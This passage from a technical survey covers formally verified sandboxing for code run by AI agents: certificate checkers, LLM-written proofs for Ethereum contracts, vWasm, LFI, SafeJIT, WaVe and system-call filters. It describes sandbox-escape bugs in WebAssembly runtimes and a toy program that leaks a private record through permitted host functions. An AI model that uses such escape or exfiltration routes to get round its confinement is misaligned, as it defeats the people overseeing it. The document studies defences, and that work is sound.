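Since w is never negative, the total is at most R × W plus a constant, a bound that grows linearly with the length of the input. A similar argument limits memory. The proof doesn't need to show that the checker's lookup table is efficient, because every attempt to find an entry uses some of the budget. None of the test certificates ran out of budget.

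The C checker has 6,616 lines. The refinement and resource proofs together have 65,261 lines, about 14 times as many as the EmbC program they cover. The Lean checker and its soundness proof add another 20,290. The researchers designed the checker and its theorems, and used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the code and the proofs. Lean then checked the proofs.

The researchers also ran both checkers on about 64 million altered certificates, and Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Such tests are useful even for a proved program because they exercise the real compiler and memory, which the proof assumes work correctly.

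Inside the kernel, Keel checks certificates 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, mainly because it stores each formula once and keeps all of them in one array. This makes almost no difference to loading times, because BCF's checker accounted for at most 1.2% of any load. Both kernels loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files.

The trusted base still includes the EmbC semantics, the assumptions about the kernel functions, the 268-line program that prints EmbC as C, and the C compiler. It also includes the part of the verifier that generates the condition. BCF's first set of patches changes about 1,400 lines of the verifier's main file, mostly for this purpose, and Keel's proofs do not cover those changes. If that code missed one path to a write, the solver could correctly refute the wrong condition and the kernel would accept an unsafe program.

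### Proofs by language models for Ethereum contracts

BCF's certificates concern small facts about numbers, which a solver can prove automatically. Proving that a whole program meets its specification has traditionally required writing the proof by hand. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had language-model agents write these proofs and used Lean to check them. Their framework, EquiVM, produces a separate proof for each Ethereum contract, and these proofs do not rely on the compiler that produced the bytecode being correct.

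The specifications are written in Stele, a language similar to Solidity, the language used for most Ethereum contracts. Stele's integers have no upper limit, so a specification has to state what happens when a sum is too large for the EVM's 256-bit numbers. The theorem states that, for every input, starting state and amount of gas, the bytecode either runs out of gas or has the same outcome as some run of the specification. For a successful run, this means the same return value and final state of all accounts. If the bytecode cancels the call and undoes its changes, the specification must do so too. When a contract calls another, the specification runs the other contract's actual bytecode under the EVM semantics, so the proof assumes nothing about that code.

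A script first drafts the specification from the contract's source code. An agent completes it, compares it with the bytecode on random inputs, and reads the bytecode to find any remaining differences. An agent then writes the proof using a library with a lemma for each EVM instruction. The proof is finished when Lean accepts it with no gaps and it relies only on permitted assumptions.

Agents completed proofs for 35 contracts with 11,146 lines of source code in total. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the effort for nine of them, all proved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These five show the range:

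| Contract | Bytecode (bytes) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Human prompts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester (a small example) | 3,865 | 74 | 19,879 | 2 | 6 |
| Morpho Blue (lending) | 15,623 | 728 | 84,090 | 1 | 14 |
| Safe (wallet) | 11,874 | 546 | 58,986 | 2 | 18 |
| Uniswap v3 pool (exchange) | 22,142 | 1,684 | 162,053 | 1 | 30 |
| MetaMorpho (investment vault) | 19,708 | 1,429 | 199,933 | 5 | 35 |

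The hours and prompts are for the proofs alone, and preparing a specification took another one to five hours. The proof for the Uniswap pool used 13.5 million tokens of new input, 659 million of repeated input and 3.7 million of output. The whole evaluation ran on two subscriptions at $200 a month each and finished within one month.

When a contract changes, an agent can adapt the old proof. For three successive changes to Safe's source code, this took 39 to 83 minutes and one prompt per change. Adapting the proof to the compiler's other method of generating code took 11 hours and 14 prompts, because most of the bytecode was different.

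This overhead is reasonable for a contract that may control a lot of money and whose bytecode never changes once it is on the blockchain, but it would make little sense for a script that an agent writes, runs once and throws away.

The work also exposed errors outside the contracts. Two proofs stalled because the EVM semantics returned nothing for memory reads of 264 bytes or more, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou corrected the semantics. In two other contracts, agents ran into a known Solidity compiler bug that the random comparisons had missed and that could leave old data in storage. The researchers recompiled both contracts with a fixed version of the compiler, so those proofs do not cover the bytecode on the blockchain. For five of the nine measured contracts, the proved bytecode matches deployed bytecode, apart from values set at deployment and, in one case, an identifying hash.

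Four of the nine theorems have extra conditions. Most of these conditions exclude only impossible situations, such as a call with more gas than any block can supply. One condition on Uniswap's v4 contract excludes requests for an enormous number of storage slots, for which the bytecode returns a malformed list.

The theorem does not compare gas use, error messages or the event records that other software reads. It also accepts any run that uses up its gas, so a contract that looped forever on every call would satisfy every specification. The trusted base includes the EVM semantics, Lean and Lean's compiler, which the proofs use for large calculations.

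A proof of this kind also cannot show that the contract is well designed. The specification starts as a translation of the source code, and agents correct it until it matches the bytecode, so a flaw in the contract's logic will normally appear in both. People still have to read the specification or prove further properties of it. For a simple token contract, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved from the specification that the balances always add up to the total supply, and the refinement proof then extended this result to the bytecode.

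## Keeping the guarantee in machine code

Processors don't run bytecode, so another program has to interpret it or translate it into machine code. A theorem about the bytecode does not cover mistakes in that program. If a compiler wrongly removes the bounds check from LOAD, for example, the guest can read the host's memory even though the proof of confinement is still correct. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) lists several implementation faults that broke WebAssembly's guarantees, including an integer overflow that corrupted memory in Chrome and a 2021 optimisation fault that let guests escape from the engines Wasmtime and Lucet.

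A host can protect itself against such faults in five ways:

- run the bytecode in an interpreter, which generates no machine code
- use a compiler with a proof that its output stays confined
- translate the bytecode into a memory-safe language and use that language's compiler
- check the finished machine code before running it
- prove a theorem about the whole executable, including any compiler inside it

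(Researchers have also verified individual lowering rules in Cranelift, Wasmtime's compiler, but correct rules alone do not amount to a theorem about the compiler's whole output.)

The interpreter is the simplest option, and for a machine as small as the example machine an auditor can read all of it. The trusted base contains the interpreter and the compiler that built it, but the guest cannot influence that compiler, because the compiler ran before the guest was loaded. Interpreters are slow, however. Measurements by Bosamiya and colleagues imply that WebAssembly programs take very roughly 7 to 20 times as long to run in an interpreter as they do when compiled by a good compiler. This hardly affects an agent's script that mostly waits for web pages, but it does affect one that processes a large file.

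### Compilers that confine their output

Bosamiya and colleagues built two WebAssembly compilers, vWasm and rWasm, to find out whether a sandbox could be both fast and provably safe.

A verified compiler usually comes with a proof that its output does the same as its input. For a language such as C, this proof does not confine anything, because it makes no promise about a program that contains a buffer overflow. The proof for vWasm is about the output alone: whatever program goes in, the code that comes out stays inside its own memory. The compiler has three stages:

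1. A front end translates WebAssembly into simpler intermediate code and optimises it. It has no proof and doesn't need one.
2. A sandboxing pass adds checks to the intermediate code. The proof covers this stage.
3. A printer writes the result as x86-64 assembly, almost one line per instruction. It has no proof, so it belongs to the trusted base.

The sandboxing pass assumes nothing about the code it receives, so a mistake in the front end can produce wrong results but cannot let code escape the sandbox. Random testing during development found more than 15 faults in vWasm that led to wrong results, none of which threatened the sandbox.

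For most memory accesses, the pass applies a bitwise AND to the address, much like PUSH 63, AND on the example machine. Address 200 would become 8, so an out-of-bounds LOAD would read cell 8 instead of trapping. The WebAssembly standard requires a trap for such an access. With vWasm, the guest may instead continue with corrupted data, but the host is safe either way.

The proof uses a model of the part of x86-64 that vWasm needs. Each state in the model has a field named ok, which keeps the value AllOk until something invalid happens, such as an access outside the guest's memory. If c′ is the compiled code and the starting state is valid, the theorem is:

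```
for every n, the state after n steps of c′ has ok = AllOk
```

An AND instruction protects an access only if it always runs before the access. The proof therefore groups each AND with the access it protects and shows that jumps can enter a group only at its start. It then shows that every group preserves AllOk. Jumps to addresses that the program computes at run time took the most work.

The proof of this theorem has about 3,500 lines, and vWasm as a whole has about 15,000, according to its developers' summary, published by USENIX. The work took about two person-years. Besides the printer, the trusted base includes the x86-64 model, the assembler, the proof language F\*, the SMT solver Z3 and the OCaml compiler, because F\* translates vWasm into OCaml. The trusted base does not include the semantics of WebAssembly, because the theorem never refers to what the input program means.

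The second compiler, rWasm, took one person-month and has no formal proof. It translates WebAssembly into Rust, whose compiler rejects code that could access memory improperly unless the programmer marks it "unsafe". The generated code starts with a line that forbids such markings. Guest memory becomes an ordinary Rust array of bytes, and Rust adds the bounds checks. A mistake in rWasm may produce a wrong program, but it will still be a Rust program without unsafe code.

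This moves the trust to the Rust compiler, which is far larger than vWasm's trusted base. In its favour, many companies rely on it for security, and its developers treat every gap in the memory guarantee as a vulnerability. But most of what it compiles comes from programmers who want their code to work, whereas someone writing a hostile guest could search for a WebAssembly program whose translation triggers a compiler bug.

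Bosamiya and colleagues measured both compilers on 30 small numerical programs. On average, rWasm's code ran 3% to 26% slower than code from three fast compilers without safety proofs, and code from a fourth, WAVM, ran almost twice as fast as rWasm's. Code from vWasm ran two to three times as fast as the interpreters but 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than the other compilers' code. Turning off vWasm's sandboxing pass changed the code's speed by only 0.2%, so nearly all of the slowness came from the simple front end, which developers could improve without changing the proof.

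In another test, the researchers compiled an old image converter with a known buffer overflow and gave it a malicious file. The ordinary version crashed in a state that an attacker could control. In the vWasm and rWasm versions, the overflow stopped the guest but not the host program.

### Checking the finished machine code

Software fault isolation (SFI) confines machine code to one part of the host's own memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) explains that a tool rewrites the code so that every memory access and every jump stays within that part. In the designs relevant here, a separate checker then examines the finished machine code, so the host has to trust the checker but not the compiler or the rewriting tool. Chrome once used this method for add-ons in a system called Native Client, and a later checker, RockSalt,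 came with a formal proof.

A verified checker can still miss faults if its specification is wrong. VeriWasm, a verified checker for the machine code that Lucet produces, missed the 2021 fault that let guests escape. Its specification did not model signed numbers correctly, according to Bosamiya and colleagues.

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) is a recent SFI system whose rules are simple enough to verify automatically. It runs native code compiled from languages such as C, not bytecode, but a host could apply the same kind of check to a bytecode compiler's output. On ARM64 processors, each guest gets 4 GiB of memory that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB. The upper 32 bits of an address therefore identify the guest, and the lower 32 bits give the position within its memory.

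LFI reserves two of the processor's registers. Register x21 always holds the start of the guest's memory, and x18 holds the address for the next access. Yedidia (2024), in *BDD-based Machine Code Verification for SFI Systems*, gives five examples of what the checker accepts and rejects:

| Instruction | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `ldr x0, [x1]` | loads from the address in x1 | rejected, because x1 may hold any address |
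| `mov x18, x1` | copies x1 into x18 | rejected for the same reason |
| `add x18, x21, w1, uxtw` | sets x18 to x21 plus the lower 32 bits of x1 | accepted |
| `ldr x0, [x18]` | loads from the address in x18 | accepted |
| `svc #0` | calls the operating system directly | rejected |

The rewriting tool replaces the first instruction in the table with the third and fourth. If x1 held an address in the guest's memory, the new code does the same as the old. Otherwise it reads from the wrong place, but still within the guest's memory.

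A guest could skip the `add` by jumping straight to the load. Such a jump would defeat the check in vWasm, so the proof had to exclude it. It does no harm in LFI, because x18 always holds a safe address. The checker can therefore check each instruction by itself.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, used this property to verify the checker. They wrote an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every instruction. It takes about 20 lines in the solver's input language. If B is the start of the guest's memory, the invariant is:

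```
x21                     equals B
x18, stack pointer      from B − 128 MiB to B + 4 GiB + 128 MiB
program counter         from B to B + 4 GiB
x30 (return address)    from B to B + 4 GiB, or one of three entry points to the host
```

The second line allows addresses slightly outside the guest's memory because some accepted instructions load from the stack and then move the stack pointer by a few bytes, which can take it past the edge of that memory. LFI's runtime, the host software that sets up each guest and handles its calls, leaves 4 GiB empty on either side of the guest's memory, so the next access through an out-of-bounds pointer traps.

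The proof must show, for each accepted instruction, that if the invariant holds beforehand, no access outside the guest's memory succeeds, and afterwards either the guest has stopped or the invariant still holds. As with the example machine, induction then extends the result to programs of any length.

Every ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran LFI's checker on every one. For each instruction the checker accepted, their tool translated its meaning from a formal specification of ARM64 into a formula and used the SMT solver Yices2 to search for a counterexample. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. Because the method runs the real checker on every possible instruction, it needs no model of the checker's code, whereas Agni has to translate the Linux verifier's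 source code into formulas.

Earlier versions of LFI had soundness bugs because the developers had accepted some instructions without realising how they changed registers. ARM64 has so many instructions that people can easily overlook such side effects, but the solver checks the full effect of each one. It found no bugs in the version that Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified, though the work revealed gaps in LFI's written specification, for example on how runtime calls behave.

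ARM's rules also leave one case unclear. If a write covers two bytes and the first is in empty memory, the processor might trap before or after it writes the second. Sotoudeh and Yedidia assumed that the trap always comes last, which is the worst case for the host, and the proof still succeeded.

The trusted base includes the ARM64 specification, the tools that turn it into formulas, the solver and LFI's runtime. The researchers also disabled part of the specification for atomic instructions, which coordinate several threads, because their tools could not process it. The proof does not cover LFI for x86-64 processors, because the checker there has to treat certain instruction sequences as single units, which makes the set of units too large to go through one by one.

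LFI has since become part of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and LLVM lists support for both kinds of processor. According to the proposal to add it, *RFC: Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, Google wants to confine third-party libraries in Android, which are a frequent source of critical security problems. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes an experiment that confines Linux device drivers in the same way. According to LLVM's *Introduce AArch64 LFI Target*, the ARM64 version reserves registers x25 to x28. The 2025 proof is about x18 and x21, so somebody would have to adapt the invariant and run the solver again before the result applied to LLVM's version.

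### SafeJIT and its theorem

A JIT compiler is an attractive target because it runs inside the engine and translates programs that an attacker may have written. According to figures cited in *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), about half of the bugs that attackers have exploited in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, were in one of its compilers. Ebner, a researcher at Microsoft, guided AI agents to build a small JavaScript engine with a JIT compiler and prove in Lean that the finished executable never crashes, whatever program it runs.

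The work builds on a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) worked from the compiled kernel's bytes instead of its source code, so the proof does not rely on the C compiler. With AI agents, they produced about 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days and found 11 bugs in the kernel. All of the kernel's machine code existed by the time they finished the proof, whereas SafeJIT generates much of its machine code while it runs.

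SafeJIT first compiles JavaScript into stack bytecode. An interpreter runs the bytecode and records which types of value each instruction receives. Once a function has run 200 times, or its loops have repeated 200 times, the JIT compiler translates it into machine code that relies on the same types appearing again. Take a loop that adds up an array:

```
for (let i = 0; i < a.length; i++) s = s + a[i];
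```

At a.length, the compiled code checks that a is an array. It skips this check at a[i], because a cannot have changed in between, but it still checks that i is within the array. If a check fails, the interpreter takes over at the same instruction. Skipping checks makes the code fast. But if the compiler skipped the array check where a might be a number, the code would use some of that number's bits as a memory address. Attacks on JIT compilers often start with this kind of error.

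SafeJIT runs as an ordinary Linux process, and the proof uses a model of such a process. In the model, a state has no next step if the process has just done one of the following:

- executed an illegal instruction
- accessed memory that doesn't exist or that it may not use in that way
- run generated code that it had not yet made executable
- run bytes that it had changed without clearing the processor's old copy of them (on RISC-V)
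- made a malformed system call, which is a request to the operating system

The theorem states that SafeJIT never reaches such a state:

```
for every command line, every file system and every starting state Linux may set up:
    every state that the process can reach has a next step or is a normal exit
```

This is the progress property from the section on proofs, applied to a real executable. The command line names the JavaScript file to run, so "every command line and every file system" includes every possible program. Ebner has one theorem for RISC-V processors and one for x86-64. Models written in Sail, a language for describing processors, define what each machine instruction does. The RISC-V model is the official one.

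The C compiler, the assembler and the linker are not in the trusted base, because the theorem is about their output. Floating-point arithmetic is also outside the trusted base. SafeJIT stores each value in 64 bits and uses the top 16 to tell pointers from numbers, so an unusual floating-point result could look like a pointer. The engine therefore tests the bits of every such result and replaces any that could be mistaken for a pointer, so the proof holds even if the processor's floating-point instructions return arbitrary bits.

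The theorem does not guarantee correct results. An engine that computed 2 + 2 = 5 or looped forever would still satisfy it. For correctness, Ebner relies on tests that compare SafeJIT's output with that of Node.js, a standard JavaScript system. Ebner chose to prove crash safety because attackers need to break it and because stating it requires no formal semantics of JavaScript.

This theorem is also weaker than the confinement theorem for the example machine. A write to the wrong object counts as a normal step if the memory is writable. The invariants used in the proof exclude such writes, but they are not part of the theorem's statement. The theorem also requires only that system calls are well formed, not that the user wanted them, so an engine that let any script read and print the user's private files would satisfy it.

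### How the proof covers code that does not exist yet

The JIT compiler's output depends on the program and on the types that the interpreter recorded, and an attacker can choose both. The proof has to cover all possible outputs. Ebner divides it into two layers, connected by a second version of the JIT compiler, written as a function in Lean. Call this function compile, and let p be a well-formed bytecode function and t any record of types:

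```
layer 1    if compile(p, t) succeeds, the code it returns is safe to run
layer 2    the JIT compiler in the executable writes exactly the code compile(p, t)
result     the JIT compiler in the executable writes only code that is safe to run
```

Layer 1 concerns what generated code does when it runs. For each bytecode instruction and each way of translating it, the proof has a lemma about the resulting machine code. The lemma for integer addition, for example, covers the checks on both operands, the addition and the overflow check. It shows that if the JIT compiler's assumptions hold at the start, the code either reaches its end with the updated assumptions holding or hands over to the interpreter in a valid state.

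The assumptions only have to be strong enough to prove safety. If the code wrongly treats a value as an integer, it computes with meaningless bits, but it packs the result as a valid integer, so nothing outside the calculation is affected. Wrongly treating a value as an array is unsafe because the code then uses bits that aren't a pointer as a memory address. The proof therefore has to show that every value the compiler treats as an array is one, but it would need to show the same for integers only if it also had to prove that the results are correct.

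Some of the compiler's analysis needs no proof. On RISC-V, SafeJIT guesses which types a loop's variables will keep and checks those guesses when the program enters the loop. If a guess is wrong, the check fails and the program returns to the interpreter. The proof holds whatever the guesses are, so Ebner did not have to verify the code that makes them. Proof-carrying code similarly checks the output of unverified code instead of verifying the code that produces it.

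Layer 2 is a proof about an ordinary C program that fills a buffer. It also covers how the new code gets into memory. SafeJIT writes the code to memory that is writable but not executable, then makes that memory executable and read-only. Nothing can change the code after that, so the proof doesn't have to cover self-modifying code. Before attempting this layer, the agents ran the Lean function on every compilation in the test suite and compared its output with the real JIT compiler's. This exposed most of the mistakes in the Lean version within seconds.

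The interpreter and the JIT compiler both assume correct stack heights and valid jump targets without checking the bytecode. The proof shows that SafeJIT's own bytecode compiler always provides them. A virtual machine that accepts bytecode from outside would need a validator proven to enforce these conditions. Ebner suggests an eBPF verifier and JIT compiler as a future project.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's method removes the C compiler from the trusted base, but Ebner argues that this does not make compiler verification obsolete. A JIT compiler is a compiler inside the executable, and most of the work on SafeJIT went into proving that the compiler's output is safe. Earlier projects, such as Jitterbug for Linux's eBPF compilers, verified JIT compilers that do not speculate on types.

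SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C, and the two proofs together have about 485,000 lines of Lean, about 75 times as many. The agents, all running the language model Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the engine, the formal models and the proofs in four weeks. A first version for RISC-V took about ten working days. The x86-64 proof went faster once one agent wrote a specification for each function, because other agents could then prove the functions in parallel.

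Ebner wrote 182 prompts, of which 68 were some form of "Excellent work, please continue!" Others changed the project's direction. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agents were not using separation logic, a method in which the proof of a function mentions only the memory that the function uses. The agents then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof to this method. Ebner did not need to read most of the proofs, since Lean checks them, but a person still had to review the theorem's statement, its axioms and the trusted base.

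On four small benchmarks on x86-64, programs ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast with SafeJIT's JIT compiler as with its interpreter. After subtracting start-up time, Ebner estimates that V8 was 2.9 times as fast as SafeJIT on one benchmark and half as fast on another, but these programs are too short for a precise comparison. SafeJIT also supports only part of JavaScript and lacks the second, heavily optimising compiler where production engines have most of their JIT bugs.

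### Two faults that the trusted model hid

SafeJIT's trusted base includes Lean, the Sail models and the model of a Linux process. The agents wrote the process model themselves, and its first version was too optimistic in two places. In both, the engine had a real fault that the proof did not reveal.

One fault involved the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of recently read instructions. A RISC-V processor may continue to use an old copy after a program has written new instructions to the same place, so a JIT compiler must request that Linux clear the cache before it runs new code. SafeJIT made this request but did not check whether it succeeded. If it had failed, the processor could have run old instructions instead of the new ones. The proof still succeeded because the process model had no instruction cache, so new code always took effect immediately.

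The other fault involved the range of memory addresses. SafeJIT stores a pointer in the lower 48 bits of a value. In the model, Linux placed everything below address 2³⁸, so every pointer fitted. That limit holds for one of RISC-V's addressing modes, but in the largest mode Linux can use addresses up to 2⁵⁶. If the engine stored the address 2⁴⁸ + 4096 in 48 bits, only 4096 would remain, and the engine would access the wrong memory.

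Before the proof began, the agents had tested SafeJIT on about 200 malformed or hostile programs and fixed the problems they found. These tests revealed neither fault, and the proof could not reveal them because its model shared the engine's assumptions. An agent that used a different language model found both within minutes when Ebner asked it to assess how strong the safety claim was and which of its assumptions were unrealistic.

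The agents then corrected the process model. It now marks every byte that the program writes, and a marked byte cannot run as code until a request to clear the cache has succeeded. It also lets Linux place memory at any address below 2⁵⁶. The existing proofs then failed at the faulty code. SafeJIT now discards new code if clearing the cache fails, and refuses memory at or above 2⁴⁷.

Ebner concludes that people should review the trusted base as carefully as the code. Wherever a model leaves out part of the real system, a reviewer can ask whether the omission makes the proof easier. Sotoudeh and Yedidia, for example, assumed the worst case from the start when the order of ARM's traps was unclear. In the corrected model of SafeJIT, almost every system call may fail, so the engine has to handle each failure. The model still leaves out multiple threads and speculative execution, and on x86-64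 it assumes that addresses stay below 2⁴⁷, which is Linux's default.

Faults can also enter through the tools that generate the models. The Sail software left out a pair of parentheses when translating the RISC-V model into Lean, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide. The project corrects this before using the model. On x86-64, a script copies the program's bytes from the executable into the proof, so the theorem applies to the real file only if the script copies them correctly. On RISC-V, Lean also checks this step.

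### What each option leaves trusted

All five options also require the host to trust the processor and the rules for which guest requests to allow. The speeds come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Option | Example | Also trusted | Speed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | a loop with one branch per instruction | the interpreter and the compiler that built it | half to a third of vWasm's speed | little for a small machine |
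| Compiler proved to confine its output | vWasm | F\*, Z3, OCaml, the x86-64 model, the printer, the assembler | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers | two person-years |
| Translation into a memory-safe language | rWasm | the Rust compiler | 3% to 26% slower than three of the four fastest compilers | one person-month |
| Checker on the finished machine code | LFI on ARM64 | the ARM64 specification, the tools that process it, the solver, LFI's runtime | close to ordinary machine code | an invariant of about 20 lines, custom tools and 20 hours of computing per layout |
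| Proof about the whole executable | SafeJIT | Lean, the Sail models, the model of a Linux process | 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as its own interpreter on x86-64 | four weeks for AI agents and one researcher |

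## Host functions: controlling what the agent can do outside the machine

Suppose the host offers a guest of the example machine two functions. Function 1 takes a record number and returns one byte from a private record. Function 2 sends its argument to an outside address and returns 0. The host permits both because the agent's job is to look things up and report results. The guest runs this program:

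```
              stack afterwards
0  PUSH 0     0
1  CALL 1     7           the host returns the private byte, here 7
2  CALL 2     0           the host sends 7 to the outside address
3  HALT
```

The program never uses LOAD or STORE, so it accesses no memory cells. It stays inside its own code, calls only permitted functions and stops after four steps. A proof of confinement therefore holds for this program, even though the private byte still leaves the machine.

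The host cannot prevent this by checking the argument of function 2, because an honest guest might also want to send a 7. It could withdraw one of the functions, but then the agent couldn't do its job. Another option is a rule that depends on history, for which the host keeps one extra bit:

```
CALL 1    sets seen to 1
CALL 2    traps if seen is 1
```

This rule stops the leak, but it also stops a guest from sending an unrelated constant after reading the record. The host must also keep the bit for as long as the guest can store anything, because if a third function writes files, the guest can save the secret in one run and send it in a later one.

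### Capabilities and argument checks

A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and lets its holder use it. The host gives capabilities to the guest one by one. A file name is different because anybody can write down the name of a private file, so the host has to decide separately whether the guest may open it.

A guest in the example machine can forge any number, since it can push any value from 0 to 255. The host therefore keeps a table for each guest that contains only what the host has already granted, so guessing numbers can't give the guest access to anything else. If entry 3 refers to a folder and entry 4 is empty, passing 3 gets the guest the folder and passing 4 returns an error. WASI's file functions work this way, with numbered handles to folders that the host opened in advance.

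*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types for the same purpose. Agents write programs in Haskell, and the function that reads a file accepts only a value of type Path. A program that passes a file name as ordinary text fails the type check and never runs. An agent can narrow its Path from a folder to one file in that folder, and can give a sub-agent less access than it has.

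Even with a capability for a folder, the host has much to check in each request. In 2023, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, in *WaVe*, listed what a WebAssembly runtime must do when a guest asks it to delete a folder:

1. Check that the text of the path lies entirely within the guest's memory.
2. Check that the path leads to a place inside the guest's assigned folder, even if it passes through symbolic links (files that redirect to another path).
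3. Translate the path into the operating system's form.
4. Make the system call with the right options.
5. Translate any error code back.

One host function in the runtime Wasmer once checked and translated the guest's path and stored the result in a new variable, but then mistakenly passed the original path to the operating system. Eight other host functions in Wasmer used the checked path.

Wasmtime had two related faults in 2026. In one, a guest with permission only to read files could still truncate them, because the host did not treat opening a file with the truncate option as writing (OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026)). In the other, the functions for linking and renaming files checked the guest's permissions for folders but not for the files themselves, which let guests overwrite files that the host had made read-only (OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026)).

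### WaVe, a verified system interface

Johnson and colleagues wanted a tool to find every missing check. They wrote WaVe, a runtime in Rust that provides WASI's 45 host functions, and proved three properties of it:

| Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Memory isolation | host functions, and the system calls they make, read and write only the guest's memory on its behalf |
| File system isolation | the guest reaches only files in its assigned folder |
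| Network isolation | the guest opens only TCP and UDP connections, and only to addresses on a list that it cannot change |

The proof needs a description of what each system call can do. A full description of Linux would be enormous, so the researchers described only seven kinds of effect, such as writing to memory or accessing a path. For the call that reads from a file, they specified which file the kernel may read and which bytes of memory it may overwrite, and left out disks and caches.

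A separate 43-line policy defines which effects the runtime may cause. For each host function, the verification tool Prusti collects the effects the function could have for any arguments and tries to prove that the policy allows them all. The list of effects exists only in the proof, like the record T in the proof of confinement. If every host function keeps the list within the policy, so does any sequence of calls, by induction.

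For files, the policy requires that a path start from the guest's folder and never climb above it. WaVe measures this by depth, which rises by one for each folder entered and falls by one for each "..":

| Path | Depth after each part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `foo/bar` | 1, 2 | accepted |
| `foo/../..` | 1, 0, −1 | rejected |
| `../foo` | −1, 0 | rejected |

The last path ends at depth 0 but lies outside the folder, so a check of the final depth alone would accept it.

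A path's depth is meaningless if part of the path is a symbolic link, so WaVe first replaces each link with its target. The proof shows that no links remain that the operating system would follow, but it does not show that the replacement is correct. A bug in the replacement could give the guest the wrong file, though only one from its own folder.

The runtime has 4,646 lines of verified code and needed 1,261 lines of proof, or about one line of proof for every four lines of code. SafeJIT needed about 75 lines of proof per line of code. WaVe's properties are simpler, and Prusti automates most of the proof. Another 1,357 lines are trusted, including the policy, 567 lines that describe Linux and macOS, and 548 lines that add missing features to Prusti. Prusti itself and the operating system must also be trusted.

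Verifying WaVe did not slow it down. In a benchmark with the database SQLite, its host functions took 1.11 times as long as the bare system calls, while those of Wasmtime at the time took 1.59 times as long. WaVe was slower than Wasmtime at opening files, where it has to replace links, but it spent less time in host functions in all seven applications tested. Johnson and colleagues credit the simple code they had to write for verification. Wasmtime also had extra code for asynchronous calls.

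Testing the description of the operating system with random inputs for 24 hours per tool revealed one bug. WaVe failed to close a folder when a guest ended, which could eventually use up the host's file handles but does not break isolation.

WaVe's guarantee assumes one thread per guest and no interference from other programs. Another program with access to the folder could replace an ordinary file with a link after WaVe has checked the path and before the kernel uses it. WaVe also relies on the operating system's unverified loader to load the guest's code.

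### A slash at the end of a path

In 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed a fault that let guests escape their assigned folder when a path or symbolic link ended in a slash. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates the fault's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists fixes for four release lines.

No proof about instructions would cover this fault, because every instruction involved does what the semantics require. A guest can write any text into its own memory and pass the text's address and length to a permitted function. The error is in how the host interprets that text, so even a perfect compiler would not have prevented it.

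Paths are hard to interpret because the host has to reproduce the kernel's rules. The usual system call for opening a path relative to a folder, openat, does not keep the path inside that folder. According to WASI's notes on path resolution, which Rust Digger reproduces, openat accepts paths that contain ".." and follows symbolic links that lead outside the folder. Its option to refuse links applies only to the last part of the path, so the host has to split the path and handle each part itself.

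On Linux, a final slash can change what a path refers to. If "notes" is a link to a folder, the path "notes" can refer to the link itself, while "notes/" refers to the folder. If the host checks "notes" but passes "notes/" to the kernel, the kernel may follow a link that the host never checked.

Trailing slashes had caused an earlier bug in Wasmtime, though not a security problem. In August 2025, wingo reported that Wasmtime could not delete a folder whose path ended in a slash (*git-wasmtime*, 2025). It split "dir.cleanup/" into the parent "dir.cleanup" and the name ".", then failed to remove ".". Other runtimes have had trouble with links too. In 2024, Wasmer let guests follow a link out of their folder if they opened it with certain options (GitLab, *CVE-2024-38358*, 2024).

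A proof like WaVe's covers this part of the host, but it depends on the trusted description of the operating system. In WaVe's description, openat follows a link at the end of a path unless the option to refuse links is set. On Linux, a final slash overrides that option. The proof could therefore accept an unsafe call unless the runtime removes the slash first.

Newer versions of Linux can do some of this work for the host. Slides from the FOSDEM conference recommend a later system call, openat2, which can refuse any path that leads out of a given folder. The kernel then applies its own path rules, so the host doesn't have to reimplement them. But openat2 only opens files. To delete or rename one, the host still has to open the parent folder and must itself handle the last part of the path.

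### Filters on system calls

If a host function is faulty, the operating system can still limit the damage. Linux has a feature called seccomp that lets a process install a filter, which the kernel runs whenever that process makes a system call. The filter is itself a small bytecode program, written in an older and simpler form of BPF than eBPF. It receives the number of the system call, the type of processor and the raw arguments, and returns a verdict. A filter that forbids new network connections might do this:

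```
load the processor type
if it is not x86-64, end the process
load the number of the system call
if it is the number for "create a socket", refuse with an error
otherwise, allow the call
```

The first check matters because the same number can mean different system calls on different processors.

Filters can only jump forwards, so every filter finishes running, and the kernel can check one in a single pass before installing it. But a filter cannot read the process's memory. When a process opens a file, the filter receives the address of the path, not its text, so it can forbid opening any file but cannot allow one folder and forbid another. A filter also applies to a whole process, while WaVe can give each guest in a process its own policy.

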